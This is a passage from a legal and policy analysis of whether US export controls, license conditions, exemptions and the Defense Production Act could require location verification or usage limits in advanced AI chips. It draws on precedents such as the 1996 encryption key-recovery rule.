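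A letter of this kind can require a company to apply for a license but not to add a chip feature. BIS would have to make the feature a condition of the license when it decided on the application. This sequence could still work, because a company that has just lost access to a market will consider terms it would otherwise reject. A chipmaker that expected a letter might add location verification to try to avoid one.

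Section 744.21 would not support a letter whose only stated reason was that a chip lacked security features. Malaysia is not one of the seven countries, so before the November rule BIS would have needed grounds, such as evidence of smuggling, to think that chips sold there might reach, for example, the Chinese military. An individual letter also binds only the company that receives it, so competitors and distributors can sell similar chips until they get their own letters.

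### What BIS has asked for so far

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to naming a chip feature. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a scheme that gave countries and companies access to large numbers of chips if they were willing to adopt security measures. Part of the scheme offered authorization to vetted data-center operators, called National Validated End Users, who had to be able to verify that chips had not left the intended country. According to rebuilding.tech, the rule expressly listed location verification based on signal delay as one possible method. Operators could choose another. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, the month when exporters would have had to start complying with most of it. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the Federal Register citation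 for the repeal.

A more useful precedent is the January 2026 rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), at 91 FR 1684. Besides keeping to the rule's performance limits, which the H200 meets, an exporter that wants case-by-case review must meet nine conditions:

1. It reports how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers, gives their performance and power figures, and explains any change in their specifications.
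2. It certifies that the exports will not delay American orders for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from American users.
3. It shows that the total computing power of the chips exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product.
4. It confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, that no barred party is involved, and that no such party will get remote access.
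5. It obtains the buyer's procedures for screening customers and gives them to BIS.
6. It lists the intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
7. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter verifies that the buyer will keep barred parties away from the chips and from algorithms trained on them. The buyer must also not pass the trained models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
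8. It describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
9. It has an independent American laboratory review every shipment in the United States before export.

None of these conditions requires a built-in security feature. When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the laboratory tests verify the chips' "performance and security", but the measurements listed in the rule concern processing power, memory and connection speed. The list is not exhaustive, and the laboratory must confirm that the chips' "technical capabilities and functions" match the application. If BIS added location verification to the application, the same laboratory could test it on a sample from each batch.

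The conditions also show how broadly BIS interprets its licensing power. A promise about foundry capacity has little to do with the particular chips in a shipment, and the term on model weights governs something the customer makes later. A requirement that the chip report its location is more closely connected to the export than either of those terms. When BIS explained the rule's legal basis, it relied on provisions that include its control list, its licensing power and the catch-all. It did not mention its power to require "measures for compliance". Exporters' acceptance of the conditions is weak evidence that every term is lawful, because they had good reason to accept unusual terms in return for access to a market that had been nearly closed.

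The Bureau of Industry and Security has since added the November 2026 controls on data centers and on the five countries with a high risk of diversion. The main changes listed in its summary of that rule do not concern the nine conditions.

Officials considered a much wider licensing scheme in between. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in March that Commerce had drafted regulations requiring US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. Small buyers would reportedly have had to install software that stops chips from being linked into clusters. That would have been a usage limit, and the license requirement would have given BIS the leverage to impose it even in friendly countries. But the government withdrew the draft on March 13, and Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI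 Chip Permits* (2026) quoted an official who called discussions of it preliminary. It is unclear how the software would have worked or who would have checked it. At most, the episode suggests that officials thought a usage limit was worth considering.

### Where conditions run out

The main limit on license conditions is that BIS can impose them only when a sale requires a license. At present, an independent German company doesn't need a license to buy the chips for its own use in Germany, so BIS can't attach a location condition to that sale. A worldwide licensing scheme would have removed this limit.

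Conditions are also easy to undo. If a later administration dropped the license requirement for Malaysia, section 750.7(i) would also end the conditions on chips already there, since those chips would become eligible for export without a license. Owners could then switch off location checks they had accepted years earlier, unless BIS had kept the requirement in another rule. A chipmaker would have to consider that possibility when deciding whether to spend money on new silicon.

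Requiring payment for a license raises a separate legal problem, because section 4815 of ECRA bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application. On December 8, 2025, President Trump nevertheless announced that the government would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. This seems hard to distinguish from an application fee if BIS would refuse the license without the payment, though supporters could argue that a share of the proceeds pays for the sale and not the application. Calling the charge a tax would not help, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

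The January rule imposes no such fee, but at about the same time the government raised tariffs on chips that met the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The rule favors only exports from the United States and requires testing there, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States on its way to China. The government may therefore be able to collect its share as an import tariff. That would formally avoid the ban on license fees, although a court might ask whether routing the chips through the United States had any other purpose.

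The ban on fees should be a small obstacle to requiring a chip feature. The cost of adding location verification is not a fee, because the government does not receive the money. A compulsory charge for using a government location server might be a fee. BIS could avoid the question by letting exporters pay a private service, much as they pay the testing laboratories under the January rule.

### Does BIS already have the power it needs?

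Burga argues in the Playbook that BIS can require a chip feature as a license condition, because ECRA authorizes it to set conditions for obtaining licenses and it already varies its controls according to a chip's technical characteristics. He is probably right about exports that need a license, but his main precedents are weak support. The diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced, let data-center operators choose how to verify location. A 2016 rule for encrypted data relaxed export controls for companies that met a security standard but did not require anyone to meet it. The January 2026 rule supports him better because it made independent testing of the hardware a condition of favorable treatment.

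Burga opposes a blanket BIS requirement for security features because it could force chipmakers to adopt mechanisms that are not yet commercially viable. He makes an exception for location verification based on signal delay, which existing chips can support. Under his draft terms for security-certified chips, location features would qualify starting 60 days after publication, and features that restrict a chip's use would qualify after 10 months. That 10-month period looks short for any feature that needs new silicon.

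He also describes BIS as chronically underfunded and understaffed, so he would make chipmakers prove that their features work. A license condition would need the same arrangement, because BIS can check during a 30-day review whether an applicant has supplied a test report, but it could hardly test the firmware in that time.

### Applying conditions to the three sales

An "is informed" letter could not create a license requirement for the data center in Texas, because it can cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

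BIS decides on licenses for Malaysia one at a time, so it could require location verification from every buyer and impose usage limits only on customers that present a particular risk. A cap on linked chips is easier to defend for a company that plans to rent to Chinese customers than for a Malaysian university. BIS may also be able to impose conditions on some chips that are already installed. Under the November rule, data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS could make a firmware update a condition of that license. The stated consequence of not applying is "future export restrictions", so the threat works best on operators that expect to need more chips.

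Tighter rules apply to the sale to China. If the chips go there directly from Taiwan, BIS will apply a presumption of denial. To qualify for case-by-case review, the company must send them through the United States, and the chips must fall below the January rule's performance limits. BIS could then add location verification as a tenth condition.

The third condition, the 50% cap, would complicate a feature that needed new silicon. If the company has shipped 100,000 of the chips to American customers, it can export up to 50,000 to China. But if it made a special version for China and BIS treated that as a different product, the company would have no American shipments of it and could export none. It would have to sell the modified chip in the United States too, which could put the new hardware in the Texas data center after all. A firmware feature would probably avoid this problem.

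Burga advises against relying on such features to justify sales to China, since a state-backed owner with physical access to the chips might defeat them. The owner could also disconnect the chips. BIS could write the license to make missed location checks a breach, but its practical remedy would be to refuse the next shipment. By then the buyer might have all the chips it needed.

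## Easier export terms for chips that carry the feature

BIS could also give chipmakers a commercial incentive to include a security feature, without requiring it, by setting looser export controls for chips that have the feature than for chips that don't. Each designer would decide whether the easier terms justified the change. Unlike license conditions, which officials negotiate for each sale, these terms would be published and apply to every seller. Designers could therefore know the terms before committing to a chip, which matters for features that need new silicon.

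BIS could rewrite the control list so that 3A090 no longer covers chips with the feature, or it could keep those chips on the list and create a license exception for them. A limit on linking chips could work with either approach, but location verification makes sense only with a license exception.

### Changing the control-list entry

A control-list entry describes a product, and BIS can narrow the entry by adding a note that excludes certain products. A note to 3A090 could exclude accelerators that the maker has locked into small groups. The designer could then sell those chips abroad, and buyers could resell them, without the license that 3A090 requires.

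Easier export terms suit a feature that limits linking between chips, because BIS restricts advanced chips largely for what they can do in large numbers. They suit location verification less well, because it doesn't make a chip less powerful. Location verification would also lose its purpose if chips that had it no longer needed a license for China, since BIS might learn that a chip was in Shenzhen but would usually have no ground to object.

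BIS could also lose more authority through the exclusion than it intended to give up. A chip made in Taiwan and excluded from 3A090 could also fall outside the foreign direct product rule, and so outside US jurisdiction. BIS would keep authority over it only in special cases, for example if it passed through the United States or if the buyer was on certain blacklists. If a Malaysian owner then broke the lock, the chip would presumably fall under 3A090 again, and sending it to China would need a license. But breaking a lock is not an export, reexport or transfer. Nobody would have promised BIS to leave the lock alone or to report its failure, so the lock would have to be strong enough to make such promises unnecessary.

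### Writing a license exception

A license exception would keep the chip under 3A090, and BIS could attach terms to the exception because section 4813(a)(5)(A) covers authorizations other than licenses. BIS could limit the exception to particular countries, require regular reports and make it a violation to switch off the location firmware. If the exception covered Malaysia but not China, the location checks could verify that chips exported to Malaysia had not been moved to China.

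The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already created a license exception that depends on what kind of chip a company makes. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which is open to chips under 3A090, but not to the most powerful ones if they are designed or marketed for data centers. An exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before a sale to China, and BIS then tells the exporter whether it may use the exception. NAC rewards companies for designing chips for other markets, such as gaming, but does not require a security feature. The same rule allowed only a short list of exceptions for advanced chips going to restricted countries, so BIS would have to add any new exception to that list.

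Burga's proposal on rebuilding.tech would have tied part of a license exception to chip security. The exception, called Low Processing Performance (LPP), let a company in a partly restricted country receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26,900,000 a year without a license. That was about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth $42.5 million. Burga would have cut the limit to 3,200,000, or about 200 H100s, in countries where he suspected smuggling, including Malaysia, but kept the higher limit for chips that BIS had certified as highly secure. One certificate would have covered every identical chip, whereas exporters using NAC have to notify BIS about shipments, which he considered cumbersome. BIS has since repealed the diffusion rule, which created LPP, so it would need a new exception to apply his idea.

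### The 2023 request for ideas and RAND's response

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for technical safeguards that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of 3A090 or 4A090 products to train large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It said that it could then exempt products with these safeguards from those entries. Its example was a product containing up to 256 accelerators that could communicate outside the group at no more than 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Each device would prove its membership with a cryptographic signature, using a key held in tamperproof silicon. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for information about their cost, timing and likely demand. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, welcomed the request and introduced its own chip-governance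 project in its comment.

RAND, a US policy research organization, took up the request in January 2024 with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues. The abstract, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes two mechanisms that could limit how buyers use high-performance chips, and mentions an analysis of attacks and defenses. One mechanism is the fixed set, or pod, which O'Gara and colleagues credit to the RAND paper. The other is offline licensing, according to Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), which proposes a simple version that chipmakers could introduce quickly through firmware.

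The exemption named in the RAND paper's subtitle would remove chips from entries 3A090 and 4A090 themselves. A fixed set is a natural candidate because BIS can define the limit in an entry by number of chips and speed, and the limit is already in place when the product leaves the factory. Offline licensing fits less well because a chip with a valid digital license is as powerful as any other, and the restriction depends on the issuer's continuing decisions about renewal. BIS would have little say in those decisions if the entry no longer covered the chip. A license exception that named the issuer and set the renewal terms would work better for offline licensing.

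The speed limit in BIS's example would make pods wait for one another. When developers split training across pods, each pod works on different data, and the pods regularly average their proposed changes to the model, known as gradients. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the gradients take up 2,000 gigabytes. Sending them at 1 gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes. If each round of computing took 10 seconds, the pods would be waiting more than 99% of the time. Slowing one direction is enough, because each pod has to both send and receive data for the averaging.

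But if the developers found a way to exchange updates only once every 500 rounds, they would compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and wait for less than 30% of the time. Compressing the updates to a quarter of their size would reduce the waiting to about 9%. As such methods improved, BIS would have to keep revising the speed in the entry, and a designer that had built to the old figure might lose its exemption.

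O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe how an owner could also tamper with a pod's root of trust, the protected hardware component that authenticates its chips, so that the pod admits more chips. An owner might instead leave that component intact and send data through each chip's connection to its host computer, though more slowly. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that owners must replace them, so the maker needs a way to admit a replacement without letting the owner enlarge the pod. With offline licensing, an owner might tamper with the meter so that it undercounts the chip's work.

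These weaknesses make it hard for BIS to write a precise standard. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the mechanisms in policy proposals had received little engineering analysis. BIS could avoid some of the difficulty by stating a security goal and judging each design separately, as Burga suggests, but designers would then be less sure what would qualify.

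### The encryption rule of 1996

CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* describes using hardware and software to track exports and restrict access to them as a new approach that has precedents. One close precedent is the US government's attempt in the 1990s to promote "key recovery" in encryption products. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a key-recovery system, an approved agent can also supply the key, so investigators with legal authority can read the data.

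The Clinton administration used export terms to encourage companies to build such systems. The main rule was *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), 61 FR 68572, issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS. It allowed companies to export recoverable products with keys of any length under a license exception after a single government review.

For two years, until January 1, 1999, the agency also let companies export products without key recovery if their keys were no longer than 56 bits. In return, each company had to submit a business plan for developing recoverable products and the key-management services to support them, and the agency reviewed its progress every six months. After the two years, exports of these 56-bit products were supposed to end, according to Cipher (1996), a computer-security newsletter.

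Some companies evidently submitted plans, because the agency later made special provision for 56-bit products covered by such plans. But companies could get the concession by submitting a plan and reporting progress, before they had a recoverable product that customers wanted. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted that the agency had not estimated the cost of developing such a product.

The Bureau of Export Administration received 45 comments on the rule, some of which objected to the policy itself. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998) acknowledged that other commenters complained about slow processing and gaps in the criteria for products and agents. In December 1998, shortly before the deadline, the Bureau dropped the business plans, the progress reviews and the requirement to name a recovery agent, but continued to allow exports of 56-bit products. In January 2000 it loosened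 the controls further, including those on mass-market products with 64-bit keys. The government never got the widespread key recovery it wanted, although it had given exporters the easier terms.

Customers had little reason to want key recovery. A foreign bank that bought a product with key recovery took on the risk that a careless agent, a thief or the US government would read its data. Programmers outside the United States could also write encryption software, so the bank could buy from foreign suppliers instead. Exporters could accept the concession and wait to see whether the government would enforce its deadline.

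Buyers should accept location verification more readily than key recovery, because it reveals roughly where a chip is but nothing about the owner's data. Buyers of advanced accelerators also have fewer suppliers to choose from than buyers of encryption software had. A limit on linking chips is closer to key recovery, since it gives the customer a worse product. BIS could avoid one mistake of 1996 by granting the easier terms only to chips that already have a working feature. But designers of new silicon would then wait years for the reward, and some might not start without an earlier commitment from BIS.

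The episode is a weak legal precedent for BIS. It shows that the agency used export terms to influence product design, and the best-known lawsuits over encryption exports challenged controls on source code as limits on speech, not the key-recovery terms. But the rule predates ECRA by 22 years, and the lack of a ruling against those terms doesn't establish that they were lawful.

### Why an exemption is hard to challenge

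The stronger legal argument for an exemption is that it relies only on BIS's clear power under ECRA to decide which exports require a license, not on the doubtful provisions that an order would need. The chipmaker can still sell chips without the feature in the United States and apply for a license to sell them abroad.

Winning a lawsuit might not help the chipmaker, because if a court struck down the exemption, the license requirement would remain and every seller would have to apply for licenses again. A competitor that could not build the feature would have more reason to sue, but BIS could answer that chips with and without the feature pose different risks.

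BIS would be in a weaker legal position if it imposed a new restriction just to have something to waive. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommends that the Commerce Department define security features that would exempt chips from new restrictions. Each new restriction would still have to satisfy section 4811 on its own. If BIS required licenses for chip exports to Germany only so that chipmakers would add location verification to avoid them, a court willing to review the decision could reasonably treat the exemption as, in effect, an order to add the feature.

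### What the easier terms must be worth

A lawful exemption can still fail if designers ignore it. A designer will compare the profit from additional sales with the cost of the feature and the loss of sales to customers who dislike it. If the feature requires new silicon that costs $200 million and the designer earns $10,000 per chip, the designer must sell 20,000 additional chips to break even. Under Burga's limits, certification would let each customer buy about 1,500 more chips a year without a license, so 14 customers would have to buy the full extra amount for the designer to break even in one year. If the feature required only firmware that cost $2 million, the designer would break even after 200 additional sales.

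Large customers would gain little from an exception of that size. A cloud company that wanted 50,000 chips would need a license whether or not the chips were certified. BIS could raise the limit for certified chips, but a failure of the feature would then have worse consequences.

Designers may also prefer to avoid a restriction in other ways than by adding a security feature that customers distrust. They can reduce a chip's performance until it falls below a threshold, or sell to American-owned data centers in Malaysia, for which the November rule requires reports but no license.

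A designer must also believe that the easier terms will last, and Nvidia's experience with the H20 gives designers reason to doubt that. To address this problem, CNAS proposes "advance export market commitments", in which the Commerce Department would promise access to foreign markets to companies that built specified features. For example, the department might promise to relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend controls to new countries.

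The model for an export promise is a contract in which a government guarantees a market for a vaccine before anyone has developed it. An export promise would probably be less reliable, because the government would have to give up a national security power that a later administration might want to use, rather than commit to spending money.

### What an exemption would do in the three sales

Chips sold to the data center in Texas are not exported, so BIS cannot offer easier export terms for them. The designer would also be unlikely to lock the chips it sells in the United States into groups of 256, because customers that train large models would stop buying them.

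An exception would be most useful for the sale to Malaysia, because the cloud firm and its supplier would avoid the license review. BIS could create one for independent cloud firms whose chips respond to location checks, alongside the existing exclusion for American-owned buyers. If BIS extended the exception to resales within Malaysia, owners whose chips arrived before the November rule might voluntarily install location firmware so that they could later sell the chips without applying for a license.

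Exempting fixed sets in Malaysia would complicate the November limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. A fixed set of 256 H200s has a combined TPP of about 4 million, so three sets in one data center would slightly exceed the 12 million threshold even if they could not work together. If BIS counted fixed sets toward the threshold, the exemption would be worth less to the data center, but if it did not, the data center could rent any number of them to Chinese companies.

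Easier terms for sales to China may offer the designer the largest reward, because BIS presumes that it will deny a direct shipment from Taiwan. An exemption would also be most dangerous there, because locked chips excluded from 3A090 could generally go to China without an application or an approved buyer, leaving the lock as the main protection. CNAS cautions that companies do not typically design commercial security hardware to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to it. BIS would take less risk by counting the feature in a chip's favor in the January rule's case-by-case review, where it could still refuse a particular buyer.

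## Whether the Defense Production Act could order a change in chip design

The export powers cannot require a feature in chips sold within the United States. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 might, because it covers a company's domestic business as well as its exports. The government could probably use it to buy chips that run location-checking firmware the maker already has. The Act is a doubtful basis for ordering a new chip design, and a weaker one for ordering a feature in every chip a company sells.

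Three of the Act's original seven titles are still in force. Title I lets the President put defense orders first and allocate scarce goods. Title III lets him pay companies to expand production, and Title VII contains several separate powers, including one to demand information. Nearly all of these powers depend on the meaning of "national defense". The term originally covered the work of the armed forces, and Congress has widened it to include homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, report for Congress, 2023).

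### A government order for chips with location verification

Under section 4511(a)(1) of Title 50, the President can require companies to perform contracts that promote the national defense before any others, and can require anyone "capable of their performance" to accept such contracts. Agencies use this power by putting a priority rating on an order. BIS runs the rating system for most industrial goods, and the Defense Department rates about 300,000 orders a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court.

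Suppose the Defense Department wants 10,000 accelerators for a Texas data center that does military work. It needs a written determination that the program promotes the national defense, and most military programs already have one. It then places a rated order requiring every chip to respond to location checks. If the chipmaker had promised the same chips to a commercial cloud provider, the provider has to wait, and section 4557 protects the chipmaker from damages for the delay. The rating also passes down to American subcontractors, such as a server manufacturer, but would be much harder to enforce against a foundry in Taiwan.

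The order covers only those 10,000 chips, and the company can sell the rest of its output without the feature. The government could cover more chips only by buying more, and Baker notes that the Act doesn't require companies to accept less than fair market value. Burga's figures for the H100 imply a price of $25,000 per chip, so 10,000 chips would cost $250 million and 500,000 would cost $12.5 billion. The government can also put a rating on a contract between two private companies, but only if that helps fill a defense order.

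A large order might still lead the designer to put new circuitry in every chip it makes. As with an export rule, though, the designer could leave the feature switched off for commercial customers.

### Products a company does not normally make

BIS's regulations allow a company to reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise (15 CFR 700.13(c)). A chipmaker that had never sold a chip with location verification could try to use this exception to refuse an order for one.

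Commerce could remove that defense by issuing a direction, so the more important question is whether the Act itself lets the government order a product the company does not make. Baker found the wording unclear. The President can require "performance under contracts", which suggests that a contract already exists, but he can also "require acceptance", which suggests a new one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the broad view that companies must accept new contracts even for unfamiliar products. Baker thought Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant it.

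Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the research group Institute for Law & AI, point out that the right to refuse comes from a regulation and not from the Act, so it does not limit what the President can require by executive order. They are right about the regulation, but this does not resolve Baker's doubt about the statute, because an executive order cannot give the President a power that Congress withheld.

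The word "capable" helps the government, since a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. But the Act lets the government compel a company to accept an order only "for the purpose of assuring such priority". That phrase fits an order that the government wants filled before other buyers' orders, but it fits less well when the government wants something nobody else is waiting for.

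The use of the Act during the pandemic did not settle the question. Neenan and Nicastro cite a count of at least 73 uses of Title I for pandemic response between March 2020 and September 2021, and the government used it to have masks and ventilators made on the government's timetable. General Motors and Ford did not normally make ventilators, but they worked with companies that did. Baker found surprisingly little litigation under the Act, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s.

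The same question arose in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic because it would not allow its Claude models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, written for the legal publication Lawfare before Hegseth's deadline passed, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the answer depended on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, it could say it was seeking an existing product on different terms, and Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the product. Rozenshtein considered the point contested but thought the Act's broad language on allocation arguably favored the government.

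An order to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. But Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept this, since they are skeptical when the executive branch claims vast powers based on ambiguous wording. He compared such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to support one of those attempts. The comparison is rough, because the FBI relied on a much weaker statute.

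Under this analysis, the legal case for ordering location verification in chips is stronger than the case for ordering usage limits. Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, so the government could describe an order for chips that run it as an order for an existing product. A chip with a secure meter and throttle, or one locked into a fixed set, would be a new product. The definition of "services" might cover the development work, but that argument is no better tested for chips than for AI models.

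A chipmaker would also have less reason to resist than Anthropic had. Buyers often specify extra security for equipment they will use themselves, and location checks need not affect a chip's performance. The chipmaker's main worry would probably be that foreign customers would suspect their chips ran the same firmware.

### Reserving chips and factory capacity

The allocation power in section 4511(a)(2) is broader. It lets the President decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, if he considers this necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Commerce could use this power to try to influence chip design without placing an order.

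Commerce might require designers to reserve 80% of their accelerators for American data centers that agreed to keep location verification running. A designer whose chips lacked the feature would then have few customers for most of its output. Alternatively, Commerce could tell foundries in the United States to give production slots first to designers whose chips had the feature. That would put strong pressure on designers that depended on those foundries, but little on those that had their chips made in Taiwan.

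Bullock and colleagues considered a similar scheme, in which the government would allocate chips to AI companies that met requirements set by BIS. They described it as a more aggressive use of Title I than any before and thought it unlikely.

The wording "upon such conditions" supports a rule of this kind, but section 4511(b) restricts it. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

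Advanced AI chips may well be scarce, but it is hard to see how the President could make the other finding. The armed forces can place rated orders if they need chips, and the purpose of requiring location verification is to stop smuggling to China, not to relieve a military shortage. He could argue that smuggling reduces the domestic supply, but that affects American buyers in general and does not establish an unmet defense need. A rule that covered only a small part of the market might not require these findings, but it would leave most chips without the feature.

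There are few precedents for using the allocation power. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Neenan and Nicastro write that no President has taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War, although a standing program still reserves civilian aircraft for military emergencies. But their source for this is a government report on 2017, so it doesn't cover the pandemic.

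Accounts differ on how the Defense Production Act was used during the pandemic. Bullock and colleagues write that the Biden administration never used the allocation power, while Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies. FEMA cited the allocation power in an April 2020 rule that barred exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval. The rule is a useful precedent for keeping scarce goods in the country, but it set no requirements for how those goods were made.

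Baker called the allocation language "broad, if not breathtaking" and suggested that its breadth made Presidents hesitate to use it. He observed that the government can sometimes get what it wants simply because a power is available. A chipmaker might add location verification voluntarily to avoid testing the limits of the allocation power.

### Production and restriction

Critics of an earlier use of the Act for AI argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. Its name supports them, as does its opening finding, which concerns American industry's ability to supply materials and services. During the pandemic, the government mostly used Title I to get more supplies.

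Bullock and colleagues find the argument unconvincing. They reply that safety testing is as much a part of advanced manufacturing as molding or machining, and that the Act's purpose is US security. Dan Farber, an environmental law scholar, also reads the Act broadly. He writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) that it seems to provide for "fairly heavy-handed economic control". Rationing in the 1950s did restrict what civilian manufacturers could do with aluminum.

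Presidents have used the Act for more than its early purpose. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. This history does not show that a court would uphold every use.

During the Korean War, the Act supported restrictions that freed materials for defense production, so the critics are wrong if they mean that it can never support one. But requiring location verification in commercial chips would not free any materials. Its purpose would be to enforce export controls, which Congress covered in a separate statute. A usage limit is even harder to defend, because it would reduce the computing power that American industry gets from the same number of chips. The objection is weak for the government's own chips, because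 a buyer can reasonably treat security as part of the product.

### Paying for the feature

Title III lets the President use loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchases to increase the supply of critical technology. He could pay a designer to develop a secure location feature, or promise to buy the first 5,000 chips that had one. CNAS's proposal for advance export commitments would instead reward a designer with access to foreign markets.

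The government can attach conditions to that money. Bullock and colleagues note that the Defense Department usually awards it through agreements that give the government significant oversight of the project. One condition could require the designer to put the feature in every version of the chip, including those sold in Texas. The government could enforce that condition under the contract without any power over chip design, but the company could turn the money down.

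Before spending money on purchases or subsidies, the President must find that the technology is essential to the national defense and that industry cannot or will not supply it in a reasonable time without help. He must also find that Title III is the most cost-effective way to get it. These findings would be hard to make for location firmware, since Nvidia has already developed some, but easier for tamper-resistant silicon that customers had not asked for. President Biden made findings of this kind in March 2023 for printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging.

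Title III money can go only to "domestic sources," meaning businesses that do the contracted work and get the components for it in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia. An American company's design work should qualify, but test chips made in Taiwan might not.

Funding is also limited. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for a single shortfall need an act of Congress, although the President can waive this requirement in some circumstances. If new silicon cost $200 million, as in the earlier break-even example, the project would cost four times the threshold.

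Congress put $1 billion into the program in 2025 without specifying what the money was for. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has used it for energy, including up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline. The appropriation does not rule out spending on chip security, but chip security would have to compete with projects that have strong political support.

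### Demanding information

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer the Act. Baker considers the section clear and the power strong. BIS normally uses it to survey industries, and the surveys can ask about suppliers, customers, manufacturing processes and data security. In November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing, which Newsroom America describes as a project under the Act.

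President Biden used the Act in a new way in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training, their protection of the finished models, and their safety test results. It also directed Commerce to collect information on the location and computing power of very large computing clusters. A separate provision about the foreign customers of cloud companies relied on IEEPA. The order did not name which part of the Act it relied on, but its wording closely follows section 705, and Commerce officials described the reporting as a survey.

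Commerce announced in January 2024 that it had begun to require reports. Republican officials and some industry groups questioned whether this was legal, but nobody had sued by July 2024, when Bullock and colleagues published their memo. They thought the critics' legal arguments were weak, but noted that earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at one time, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The order shows that an administration was willing to use section 705 for AI, but not that the courts would have allowed it.

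BIS could adapt this approach to chips by requiring the designer to report the serial number, buyer and delivery address of every accelerator, including those sold in the United States. It could then require the data center in Texas to report every three months which chips it still had. If the first report listed 10,000 chips and the next listed 8,000, BIS could ask where the other 2,000 had gone. It could also ask for the results of any location checks that the companies already ran. According to Baker, the section supports access to facilities as well as records, so officials could visit the data center and count the chips themselves.

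Section 705 does not let BIS require companies to create a new way of locating chips. A company can comply by reporting what it knows or can learn from its records, and a power to collect reports is a poor basis for making it add a security key to a processor. The information must also help the government administer the DPA. BIS could plausibly justify a request by saying that it was studying the country's supply of AI chips, but its case would be weaker if it said openly that it was looking for smugglers. If a company asks, the section keeps its answers confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defense.

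Title VII also offers a voluntary route. If competing chipmakers agreed to sell only chips with location verification, they might face an antitrust suit. Section 708 gives them a defense if the President has approved the agreement and they act within it. FEMA sponsored such an agreement for medical supplies in August 2020, after the Attorney General found that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. An agreement on location verification could cover domestic sales, but only for companies that chose to join.

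### When the Act expires

Most of the DPA will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Most of its powers have always had an expiry date, and Congress has usually renewed them for several years at a time. The last long extension ran out on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not act until November, when it extended the Act to January 30, 2026. In December, it moved the date to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

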